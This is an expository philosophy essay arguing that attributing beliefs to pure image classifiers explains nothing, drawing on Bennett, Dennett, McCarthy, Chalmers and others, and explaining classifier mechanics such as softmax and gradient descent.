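# Whether machine learning systems that only classify can be said to have beliefs

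## What a classifier does and what it means to attribute a belief

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. A good one returns "dog" for a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn. A pure classifier is a trained system that only maps each input to a label, or to scores over labels, and has no influence on what it receives next.

Does such a system believe that there is a dog in the photograph? People who work with classifiers often talk as if it does ("it thinks the husky is a wolf"). In philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006) points out that this need not involve reflection, since most people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. So the fact that a classifier does not reflect does not settle whether it has beliefs.

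According to one argument in the philosophy of mind, a classifier has an internal state that stands for dogs, but calling that state a belief explains nothing because it does too little of what beliefs do. No single author has made the whole argument. Its parts come from several writers, some of whom were thinking about animals and some of whom would reject the conclusion. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how classifiers work and some idea of what a belief is.

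### How a classifier learns and runs

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers. A very small colour image, 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier in the Stanford CS231n (2025) lectures combines these with a table of 30,720 adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each of ten labels. Each label has its own row of weights, which the University of Washington's *Loss Functions Optimization* lecture describes as a template, so the better the picture matches the dog template, the higher the score for "dog".

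A neural network puts further layers between the pixels and the scores. *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) briefly describes how this works for pictures. Each unit in the first layer encodes the colour of one pixel. The activation of each unit in a later layer depends on the signals from the layer before and on the weights of the connections, which can be positive or negative. The activations of the last layer stand for categories. AlexNet, the 2012 network that popularised this design for photographs, had eight layers of learned weights.

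The raw scores can be any numbers at all, so engineers usually convert them into probabilities with a function by the name of softmax. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose there are three labels, and a photograph produces the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1:

| Label | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
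| dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| wolf | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| cat | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that a gap of 1.0 between two scores always makes the higher-scoring label about 2.7 times as probable as the other. If the user wants only the top label, the program can skip the conversion to probabilities and pick the label with the highest score.

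There are two reasons to be cautious about reading the 0.66 as the classifier's degree of belief that there is a dog. First, the figure is a share among three labels, so a photograph of a teapot would also produce three numbers that add up to one. Second, philosophers commonly tie degrees of belief to betting. Someone who is 66% confident that there is a dog should pay up to 66 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if there is one and nothing otherwise, but a pure classifier cannot take or refuse a bet.

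The weights start out random and become useful through supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the correct output. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. For the photograph above, the loss is about 0.42 if the human annotators marked it "dog", 1.42 if they marked it "wolf", and 2.32 if they marked it "cat".

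The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent. With softmax and cross-entropy, the error signal for each score is the probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. In the example, the error signals are −0.34 for "dog", +0.24 for "wolf" and +0.10 for "cat", so the step raises the dog score and lowers the other two. Wehrwein explains in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent* that, in practice, the program estimates each step from a small batch of examples because using the whole collection every time would be slow.

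When the loss stops falling on pictures held back for testing, the engineers freeze the weights and put the network to use. From then on, the same photograph yields the same scores, whatever came before it. If the label is wrong, nothing in the network records the mistake, and the label has no effect on which photograph a pure classifier receives next. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is different. As Xu summarizes it in *Deep Learning*, the system gets a reward but is not told which action to take, and its outputs affect what it encounters later.

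Researchers look for representations in the activations of the middle layers, between the pixels and the scores. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that not every pattern of activity is a representation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and can be right or wrong about it. In his account, theories of what makes a state stand for dogs mostly appeal to information, meaning that the state correlates with dogs under the relevant conditions, such as those of training, or to use, meaning that the state drives further processing and behaviour related to dogs. Researchers can check for information by seeing which pictures make a unit active, and for use by altering the unit's activity and watching how the outputs change.

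A late-layer pattern that is strong for photographs of dogs and raises the dog score modestly meets both tests. It can also be wrong, as when a photograph of a wolf triggers it. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would hold in its weights. The dog pattern is a candidate for the momentary belief "there is a dog in this picture", and it lasts for a single pass through the network. General information is harder to locate. Rosa describes a network that maps symptoms to diagnoses and so contains the information that patients with certain symptoms have flu, although no formula in it expresses this.

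So the argument can grant that a classifier has representations. Everything turns on what more a belief requires.

### Three accounts of belief

Most philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards something that can be true or false. One person may hope that there is a dog in the garden, while another fears it and a third believes it. They have different attitudes towards the same proposition. Philosophers have offered different accounts of what makes an attitude a belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that matter most here.

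Representationalists hold that a believer has an inner representation with the right content, and that this representation plays a belief-like role. For Jerry Fodor, who thought of representations as sentences in a language of thought, that role requires the stored sentence to be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Fred Dretske started with simpler systems. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them, in the northern hemisphere, down and away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is. Dretske nevertheless denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and available to guide behaviour. He thought that how rich the set must be was largely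 a question of terminology. Unlike the bacteria, a classifier has learned, but what it has learned guides only the choice of a label.

Dispositionalists treat internal mechanisms as incidental to belief. On their view, to believe that there is a dog in the garden is to be disposed to act and react as though there were one. The believer would, for example, say so when asked, be surprised to find the garden empty, and keep the cat indoors. The encyclopedia gives the example of an alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. We would naturally credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines without knowing what is inside his head. More recent dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as feeling surprise without showing it. The classifier has only one disposition from this cluster, to return "dog", which resembles assent.

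Interpretationists, chiefly Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, look for a pattern in behaviour that an outside observer can capture by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but an observer can see why they belong together by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. On Dennett's view, having that belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs.

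People can predict a classifier's output without attributing beliefs to it, so its predictability does not show that it has beliefs on this last account. Someone who wants to predict its output for a new photograph will look at the picture, see a dog and predict "dog" rather than multiply out millions of weights. This prediction relies on knowing what the system is for, much as one predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the hour it was set for. Dennett calls this way of predicting the design stance.

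Many philosophers in all these camps are also functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. The encyclopedia lists four causal relations that they have often taken as characteristic. Reasoning from other beliefs produces belief, and so does perceiving something in good conditions. A belief that some action would bring about a result, together with a desire for that result, produces an intention to act. And believing something tends to lead to asserting it. The classifier has a rough counterpart of the perceptual relation and, if we generously count its output as assertion, of the last one too. It draws no inferences from one label to another, and it forms no intentions. Having two of the four relations is weak support for attributing a belief to it, because the missing relation between belief, desire and action is the one that lets beliefs explain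 what people do.

### How a belief and a desire explain an action

A woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and that the umbrella will keep the water off, and she wants to stay dry. Her beliefs alone don't explain the action, since a person who likes getting wet may hold the same beliefs and leave the umbrella at home.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, bases the attribution of thoughts to animals on the idea that neither belief nor desire explains behaviour without the other. Cognitive explanation is possible only because an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. But if an interpreter can adjust both the belief and the desire freely, some combination will fit any behaviour. For example, an interpreter could explain an animal's scream at an eagle by saying that the animal wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would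 make the eagle fall dead. Bennett uses two constraints to rule out such explanations. An animal's beliefs must connect with its surroundings and with what its senses can detect, and its basic desires must stay fairly constant over time, apart from changes with a visible source, such as a recent meal.

On a belief-desire explanation, the classifier returned "dog" because it believed that there was a dog in the picture and wanted to give the correct label. A perverse rival explanation is that it believed there was no dog and wanted to give the wrong label. Both predict the same output for every photograph. Bennett's first constraint counts against the rival, since the internal state does correlate with the presence of dogs. His second constraint doesn't help, because both supposed desires are constant. A person's other behaviour would soon reveal a wish to mislead, but a pure classifier has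 no other behaviour, so the only evidence for the desire is the set of labels it is supposed to explain. The plain statement that the network maps pictures of dogs to "dog" yields all the same predictions without attributing a belief or a desire.

There is a dispute about what kind of explanation this is. Many psychologists follow Davidson in assuming that people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, contends that Davidson's argument for this is unsound and that recent experiments fit well with Gilbert Ryle's rival view. The case against attributing beliefs to a classifier should not depend on who is right, so a "state" that explains behaviour should include a stable disposition as well as an item stored in the head.

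### The argument in premises

Put as simply as possible, the argument is this:

1. Attributing a belief to a system explains its behaviour only where some state of the system has a systematic role, that is, where the same state works in expectation, inquiry, action and revision across many situations.
2. That role includes serving as a hypothesis, prompting questions and undergoing revision in the light of feedback.
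3. The states of a pure classifier do none of these things.
4. So attributing beliefs to a pure classifier explains nothing.

Premise 1 draws mainly on Bennett. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) maintains that attributions of thought are essentially explanatory, and that nothing would justify them if they did not explain behaviour. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) adds what he calls the unity condition, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. An animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory cues, meets this condition, but he suggests that a thermostat does not.

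The sources of premise 2 are more scattered. A hypothesis here is a representation from which a system derives expectations, and which it revises when they fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Grace Helton and Carolina Flores with the view that believing requires a capacity to update rationally, which supports the demand for revision. Rosa argues that some states of uncertainty have a question as their content and do not reduce to attitudes towards any statement. He points out that a creature able to be uncertain whether there is a predator in a cave has an advantage over one that can only believe that there is one or that there isn't. But he thinks that a neural network of the right design can be uncertain, so he supports one part of premise 2 and opposes premise 3.

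Premise 2 looks like the part of the argument most open to objection. Asking questions and testing hypotheses are not among the four causal relations on the functionalists' list, so a critic can fairly object that the premise models belief on scientific inquiry. If every belief must actually have prompted a question, many ordinary human beliefs fail to qualify, including most people's belief that they have heads. A weaker reading requires only that the state be fit for these uses if the occasion arises. This reading is far easier to accept, and it still seems to exclude the classifier, because its weights are frozen and it only runs from picture to label, so no such occasion can arise.

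Premise 3 is partly true by definition, because a system with no influence on what it receives next cannot test anything by acting and observing the result. Its inner states might still serve as hypotheses, depending on what happens in the middle layers. During training, however, errors do change the weights. Defenders of the premise mean the finished network, so they need to explain why those earlier corrections do not count.

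If the premises are true, attributing beliefs to the system explains nothing. Concluding that the system has no beliefs takes a further step. Interpretationists can take it immediately, because they hold that a belief just is a pattern that the attribution captures. A representationalist might hesitate, and allow that a state could have the right content but no effect. Such a state would still have to play a belief-like role to be a belief, so the representationalist has only a little reason to hesitate.

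Chalmers would resist the claim that attributing a belief to a classifier adds nothing. He thinks that behaviour usually has several good explanations. An explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict better, but one in terms of goals and models of the world may be easier to grasp and may reveal generalisations that the algorithm hides. He grants even a thermostat "generalized propositional attitudes", a deliberately undemanding notion on which it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70, though he allows that it may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, since both sides can accept that the classifier represents a dog and that saying so helps to explain its output. According to the argument, calling this representation a belief adds nothing further. To show otherwise, one would need to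 find some behaviour of the classifier that we could predict by attributing a belief to it but not by attributing only a representation.

None of this implies that machines cannot have beliefs. The premises concern what a system's states do, so a machine whose states had the systematic role would meet the requirement. Bennett says explicitly that his condition concerns the degree and kind of complexity in behaviour, not the difference between animals and artifacts. Work on language models often takes the same conditional form. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation must satisfy to be usefully counted as a belief. It concedes that language models may contain no such representation, in which case attributing beliefs to them would be unhelpful or at least much less helpful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*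 (2026) observes that no theory of belief is universally accepted, but that many would allow certain kinds of AI system to have beliefs. Denying beliefs to all machines requires a different sort of premise, for instance that belief requires a mind and that no machine has one.

Consciousness is a separate matter too. Chalmers and Rosa both set it aside because anyone who makes it a condition of belief must first settle whether machines are conscious. Some philosophers do connect belief to consciousness. Declan Smithies, for example, holds that to believe is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it, so on his view a classifier that feels nothing has no beliefs, however complex the functions of its internal states. The argument from explanation does not depend on this view. It would apply equally to a pure classifier that had experiences, because those experiences would not affect which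 label it produced.

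## Why one belief must explain many kinds of behaviour

According to premise 1, attributing a belief to a system explains what it does only if the same state affects its behaviour in many situations. A thermostat is a good test of this because it does so little. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats can have beliefs. He thought the claim was correct, though he admitted that he also made it to provoke.

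### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy says it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also gives it the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. It also does not understand the concept of "too cold", because those words belong to our language and not to the device.

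McCarthy conceded that people can understand a thermostat well without ascribing beliefs to it, but he expected such ascriptions to be more useful with complicated programs. If a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, does not run somebody's program, a repairer can ask whether the system believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. The repairer can often check this while knowing little about the code. McCarthy called such reasons for ascribing beliefs epistemological, because the ascriptions help people cope with the limits on what they can observe and calculate.

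He did find one modest benefit in ascribing beliefs to thermostats, which is that the same beliefs apply to all possible thermostats even though their mechanisms differ. A thermostat with a bending metal strip has little in common physically with one that uses an electronic sensor, yet both "believe" that the room is too cold. But the plain rule that the heating comes on when the room is a degree too cold also holds for both, so this is no reason to prefer the description that uses beliefs.

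McCarthy's general standard is more demanding than his thermostat example suggests. He wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to close a window, put on a jumper or ask whether the boiler has broken, depending on what else she knows and wants. When the same belief is ascribed to a thermostat, we expect only that one switch will close, so most of the information is lost. Just as much is lost when we ascribe the belief that there is a dog in front of it to a classifier that returns "dog", rather than to a person.

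Perhaps McCarthy was using the word "belief" in a new way. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, presents McCarthy's account as an early case of AI research giving a technical definition to a familiar term. On that reading, McCarthy does not disagree with premise 1. A classifier could have beliefs in the technical sense and still lack the kind of state that explains what people do.

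### Chess computers, lecterns and real patterns

Dennett's early account was about as permissive as McCarthy's. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict from the intentional stance. Dennett's main example was a chess computer. The best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did better to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether one calls its states beliefs or "belief-analogues".

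An obvious worry is that anything might then count as having beliefs. Dennett (1981) raised this worry himself in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern were a rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would not move, and it doesn't. Dennett answered that this attribution gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to fit.

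That answer seems to make having beliefs depend on how ignorant the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything human beings do from physics alone, and so would not need to attribute beliefs to us. In Dennett's example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and the Martians can calculate the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern. This strongly supports premise 1, because it implies that attributing beliefs is valuable for the way it groups physically very different events.

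Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture of 900 black and white dots to make the notion of a pattern more exact. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few dots out of place, a shorter message can give the rule and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. As random noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer makes the message shorter.

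Attributing beliefs to a system can greatly reduce the work of predicting what it will do. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. A big enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognises this can predict what the grid will do by working out a good chess move, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

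A classifier's behaviour also contains a real pattern. Suppose it has sorted 1,000 photographs under ten labels and got 50 wrong. A full list of its answers takes about 3,320 bits. Someone who can see the photographs needs only the rule that the label matches what the picture shows, plus the 50 exceptions, which take about 660 bits. If 30 of the errors occur because the classifier labels every dog on snow a wolf, adding that as a second rule reduces the exceptions to about 260 bits. We can state both rules without mentioning belief, and adding that the classifier believes its labels and wants to be right would make the description longer without removing any exceptions.

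Dennett did not think that all intentional systems are equal, and he returned to the thermostat to explain why. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to heat. He then imagined giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear that can hear complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. These additions give each belief-like state "more to do", because the device can arrive at it in more ways and use it as a premise in more reasoning. They also make the device harder to use for anything but heating rooms.

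A classifier has richer inputs than a thermostat, but its outputs are just as simple. Weights that respond to ears and muzzles would be useless for regulating a water tank, so the input side ties the network's dog pattern quite firmly to dogs. On the output side, "dog" is a position in a list of scores, and the user can connect it to a photo album, a pet door or a burglar alarm without changing the network.

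### Bennett's single-mechanism condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, states the unity condition behind premise 1 more exactly. A single explanation of the form "it did what it thought would get it food" (or some other goal) must cover a whole class of the system's behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A mechanistic generalisation, in his sense, is one in which all the inputs belong to one sensory kind and all the outputs to one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings.

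A thermostat does not meet this requirement. "It does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" describes the same events as "its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70", and the second statement mentions no goal. Bennett concludes that the first statement is false, not just superfluous.

An animal that hunts for food passes this test. Its episodes of running, digging, climbing and keeping still have no kind of stimulus or movement in common, but each time the animal had evidence that what it was doing would get it food. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit, even if the observer doesn't know which movements it will use.

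A full physiological description of an animal's brain would cover its sleeping and grooming as well as its hunting, and Bennett argues that nothing in the description would pick out the food-seeking episodes as a group. This is a reply to the possible objection that every brain is a single mechanism if one describes it fully enough.

The chameleon is a harder case. It seems to flick out its tongue because it wants the fly and thinks that this is the way to get it. But if a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controls the whole performance, Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that this rules out intentional explanation for any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus,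 but he thinks a creature satisfies his condition if it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of sensory clues.

This concession makes the classifier harder to dismiss than the thermostat. Its outputs are all of one kind, but its inputs are not obviously all of one kind. It returns "dog" for both a close-up of a spaniel's face and a photograph of a distant greyhound on a beach, though the two may share hardly any pixel values. But to satisfy the condition, the photographs must have nothing in common except that each is evidence that returning "dog" would get the system something it wants, and these photographs also both show dogs. "Shows a dog" is not a sensory kind in Bennett's strict sense, but it covers the same pictures without mentioning a belief or a goal.

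Bennett reasons similarly about monkeys' alarm calls. If monkeys call only when the call will send others up trees, we should not say that they call to make the others believe a leopard is near, because the simpler aim of sending them up trees covers every case. The same preference for the simpler description supports saying that the classifier represents dogs, but nothing further. However, Bennett treats this as a matter of degree and allows that in intermediate cases talk of beliefs is "so-so". A defender of classifiers could reasonably claim that talk of their beliefs is "so-so" too.

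Having many labels does little to strengthen the case that a classifier has beliefs. The same dog pattern might raise the scores for "dog", "mammal" and "pet" together, so one state would have three effects. But each effect is still a number in a list, and the network does nothing with any of them.

Our inability to follow the workings of a large network does not strengthen the case that it has beliefs. Donald Davidson read Bennett as implying that a creature could stop counting as having beliefs when somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Ignorance of the mechanism may entitle people to talk of beliefs for want of anything better, but he regards this as the weakest justification for doing so. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs are largely of this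 sort.

### What people take for granted when they ascribe beliefs

Premise 1 also fits how people ordinarily choose which beliefs to mention. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) describes how Sally upends her fruit basket while looking for her lost keys. She presumably believes that she owns a fruit basket, but people asked what she is thinking would naturally answer that she believes her keys might be in it, because that belief explains what she is doing.

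Sally's belief might produce only this one action, if the keys fall out at once. This is consistent with premise 1, which concerns what a state can do across situations. If the basket had been out of reach, she might have asked a friend to look in it. If she had seen someone about to throw the fruit away, she would have stopped them. A classifier's dog pattern could not produce other kinds of behaviour in other situations.

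Discourse analysts, who study what people do with words, have found that when people say someone knows or believes something, they generally presume a broad disposition of this kind. Saying that a child knows how to count implies far more than that she once said "one, two, three" while pointing at some blocks. She should also be able to count spoons, start from the other end of the row and object when somebody skips one. No description of bodily movements would cover all of these actions.

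Young children often fail at counting tasks. The psychologist Rochel Gelman and her colleagues nevertheless credited preschool children with knowledge of the principles of counting, and blamed the failures on the demands of the tasks. They had to explain the failures because a child who knows the principles should be able to apply them in all these tasks. If a classifier calls a spaniel a cat, it is much harder to argue that it knew better, because it has no other behaviour that could show the knowledge. At most, researchers might find that the dog pattern was active in a middle layer, which would be further evidence of a representation.

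Errors alone prove little. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which is about language models, concludes that a lack of robust behaviour is not a conclusive case against mental states. The objection to the classifier is that it has only one kind of behaviour, which would be true even if it never made a mistake.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

A belief and a desire can be made to fit everything a classifier does, but this is not evidence that it has beliefs, because the same is true of every system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) showed this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* for a simple mathematical model of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step.

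In their model, an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. To interpret the system, the observer invents an environment that reacts to its outputs, supplies its next inputs and marks each step as a success or failure. The system need not be able to tell whether it has succeeded. The environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve. The interpretation is permissible if the system's actual behaviour gives the system the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

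Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. One way to find one is to invent an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does, so that all behaviour is equally good. For every deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs, there is also an environment where its actual behaviour is better than any other. In that environment, the system loses all chance of success as soon as it does anything else.

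A pure classifier with frozen weights can be treated as deterministic. We can therefore say that it believes it will fail for ever unless it answers "dog" to this picture, "wolf" to that one, and so on through every possible picture. This interpretation provably fits everything the classifier does, even when it labels a husky "wolf", because on this interpretation "wolf" was the answer it had to give. But as with Dennett's lectern, nobody could state the belief without first working out what the classifier would do. The only compact way to state it would be to write out the network itself and put "it believes that it must do the following" in front.

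The model also affects premise 2. After the system receives a new input, one permissible interpretation of the system is always an updated version of the old one. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded. This result can fail if the model limits the system's memory. An observer can therefore attribute changing beliefs even to a classifier whose weights never change. For the revision requirement in premise 2 to exclude anything, it must require a change in the system that affects what it does later.

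McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank the permissible interpretations, and they suspect that studying systems with limited cognitive resources may provide an answer. McCarthy preferred the ascription that explains the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, which is why he assigned none to stones. Another possible criterion comes from Millhouse (2021), who proposes that when a physical system properly instantiates a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation.

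Conditions like these count heavily against the trivial belief, because its description is as long as the network's, but less strongly against "it believes that there is a dog in the picture", which is short. Ruling out that shorter attribution requires comparing it with an explanation that doesn't use beliefs, as Bennett does. The formal result therefore shows that some further condition is necessary, but not whether the condition in premise 1 is the right one.

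### Explanations that are good enough

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends using beliefs and desires to explain the type of system at issue here. He discusses supervised systems, especially neural networks, that help to decide who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment. Critics object that such explanations are incomplete and unfaithful to how a network calculates its answer. Zerilli replies that people who want to know whether a decision was justified often need neither completeness nor fidelity. In many cases, they need only an explanation that has the structure of reasons, or something close to it, and lets them track what the system does.

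Zerilli bases his approach on how institutions explain human decisions. They might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because he wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed the offender was remorseful. Nobody expects an account of the judge's neurons. Zerilli puts humans in the same class as convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images, because nobody can follow the workings of either step by step.

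Suppose a bank's classifier rates an applicant as a bad risk, and the bank tells her that the system believed her debts would lead her to default and wanted to avoid defaults. This explanation is useful because it lets her check whether the bank had the right figure for her debts, whether debts of that size predict default, and whether a smaller debt would have changed the result. If "explains nothing" in the argument's conclusion means that talking about classifiers' beliefs never helps, Zerilli has good grounds for rejecting that conclusion.

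But the applicant could make all the same checks if the bank told her that her debts had pushed her risk score over its limit. The wish to avoid defaults also belongs to the bank. If the bank refuses the loan, declines to raise her credit limit and asks for a guarantor, one belief about her can explain all three. Attributing that belief meets the requirement in premise 1, but the believer is the bank or its staff. Zerilli's argument does cover pure classifiers, but it supports the claim that belief-like explanations of their outputs can be good enough for judging decisions, which might be true even if the classifiers have no beliefs.

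List (2025) draws a stronger conclusion in *Can AI systems have free will?*. Dennett defines intentional systems by the success of the intentional stance, whereas List treats that success as evidence of real agency. Physicists accept that gravity is real because it explains so much. Similarly, if people cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, this is good evidence that it really is one. This holds even though a lower-level description also exists. Human beings have one too, and political scientists still explain votes by what voters believe and want.

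List's position gives some initial support to the claim that a classifier has beliefs. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and the dog pattern might qualify on that definition alone. He also recommends looking for causes at whatever level gives real control over the outcome. Altering the dog pattern changes the dog score predictably, while altering a single weight usually does very little, so the pattern is the better cause to cite. Citing such patterns also helps answer the contrastive questions that List thinks good explanations should address, such as why a diagnostic system returned a positive result and not a negative one.

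The difficulty is with desire, because an intentional agent, for List, must also represent a state of things to be achieved, or rank several such states. An engineer can change a chess program's goal so that it tries to lose, without changing its information about the board. A frozen classifier has no obvious goal that could be changed in this way. Accuracy was the target of the training program, which produced a set of weights that turn pictures into scores. People can also predict and explain those scores without mentioning a goal, so treating the classifier as an agent is not indispensable, and List's argument lacks the evidence it needs. A classifier whose outputs made sense only on the assumption that it was pursuing a goal would provide that evidence.

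### Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Evans's generality constraint

In the philosophy of mind, "systematicity" usually means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, which is different from the systematic role in premise 1. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They inferred that thoughts have parts which recombine, as the words in sentences do, and argued that the neural networks of the time did not explain why these abilities come together. Gareth Evans had earlier proposed a related principle, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It implies that someone who can think that Harry is tall, and who has the idea of being bald, can also think that Harry is bald.

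These principles are about which thoughts a thinker can have, while Premise 1 is about how much a single state does. A system could satisfy either requirement without the other. For example, a classifier might have 2,000 labels that combine 20 nouns with 5 verbs, so that it can return both "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog". If its inner states recombined in the same way, it would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement within this small domain, but it would use those states only to return labels. Conversely, Bennett's hunting animal might be able to use the belief that there is a rabbit in the burrow in a dozen ways but unable to entertain most rearrangements of it.

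A belief whose parts can be recombined can explain more kinds of behaviour, because recombination makes reasoning easier. Someone who believes that the dog is chasing the cat, and that whatever chases the cat will get scratched, can conclude that the dog will get scratched only if she can pick out the part of the first belief that is about the dog and reuse it in the conclusion. But recombination only makes such inferences possible, and the classifier with 2,000 labels would not draw them.

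## From carrying information to serving as a hypothesis

The dog pattern in a classifier's late layers is active when a photograph shows a dog, and it raises the "dog" score. This does not satisfy premise 2, which requires a belief to be able to serve as a hypothesis. An internal state can relate to dogs in three increasingly demanding ways. It may merely correlate with them, the system may use it because of that correlation, or the system may treat it as a conjecture by drawing expectations from it and changing it if they fail. The argument about belief depends on the difference between use and conjecture, while most disputes about whether neural networks have representations concern the difference between correlation and use.

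### Information that a system does not use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation". In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. In this sense, every layer of a classifier represents the photograph being classified. This usage is convenient for engineers because they can compare layers without first deciding what counts as a real representation.

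Correlation alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something. Baker and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses that flip her view, who reaches left for an object on her right. We would naturally say that she misrepresents where the object is, yet her visual states carry as much information about its position as anyone else's. The same difficulty arises for a classifier whose dog pattern responds to both dogs and wolves on lawns. The pattern correlates well with the mixed category "dog or wolf on a lawn", so we can say that it gets the wolves wrong only by appealing to what the pattern is for.

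A state can also carry information that makes no difference to what the system does. In networks trained only to sort objects into categories, researchers can tell from the middle layers which way an object is facing, although the task doesn't require it. Unless the network uses this information to choose the label, it is an example of what the philosopher Robert Cummins and his colleagues, in *Representation and unexploited content*, call unexploited content, which is content that a representation has but that the system cannot currently exploit.

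Suppose a visitor uses a street map only to count the turns to her hotel, and later learns to read distances from it. She doesn't need a new map, because the distances were there all along. Cummins and colleagues argue that such cases are a problem for theories that derive a state's content from its function, as Dretske's does, because those theories have trouble explaining how a state could have content that the system has never used.

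Information that a classifier encodes but never uses supports the claim that the classifier represents more than its labels show, but not the claim that it has beliefs, because information that never affects the output cannot explain the output.

### Ramsey's objection that detectors are only relays

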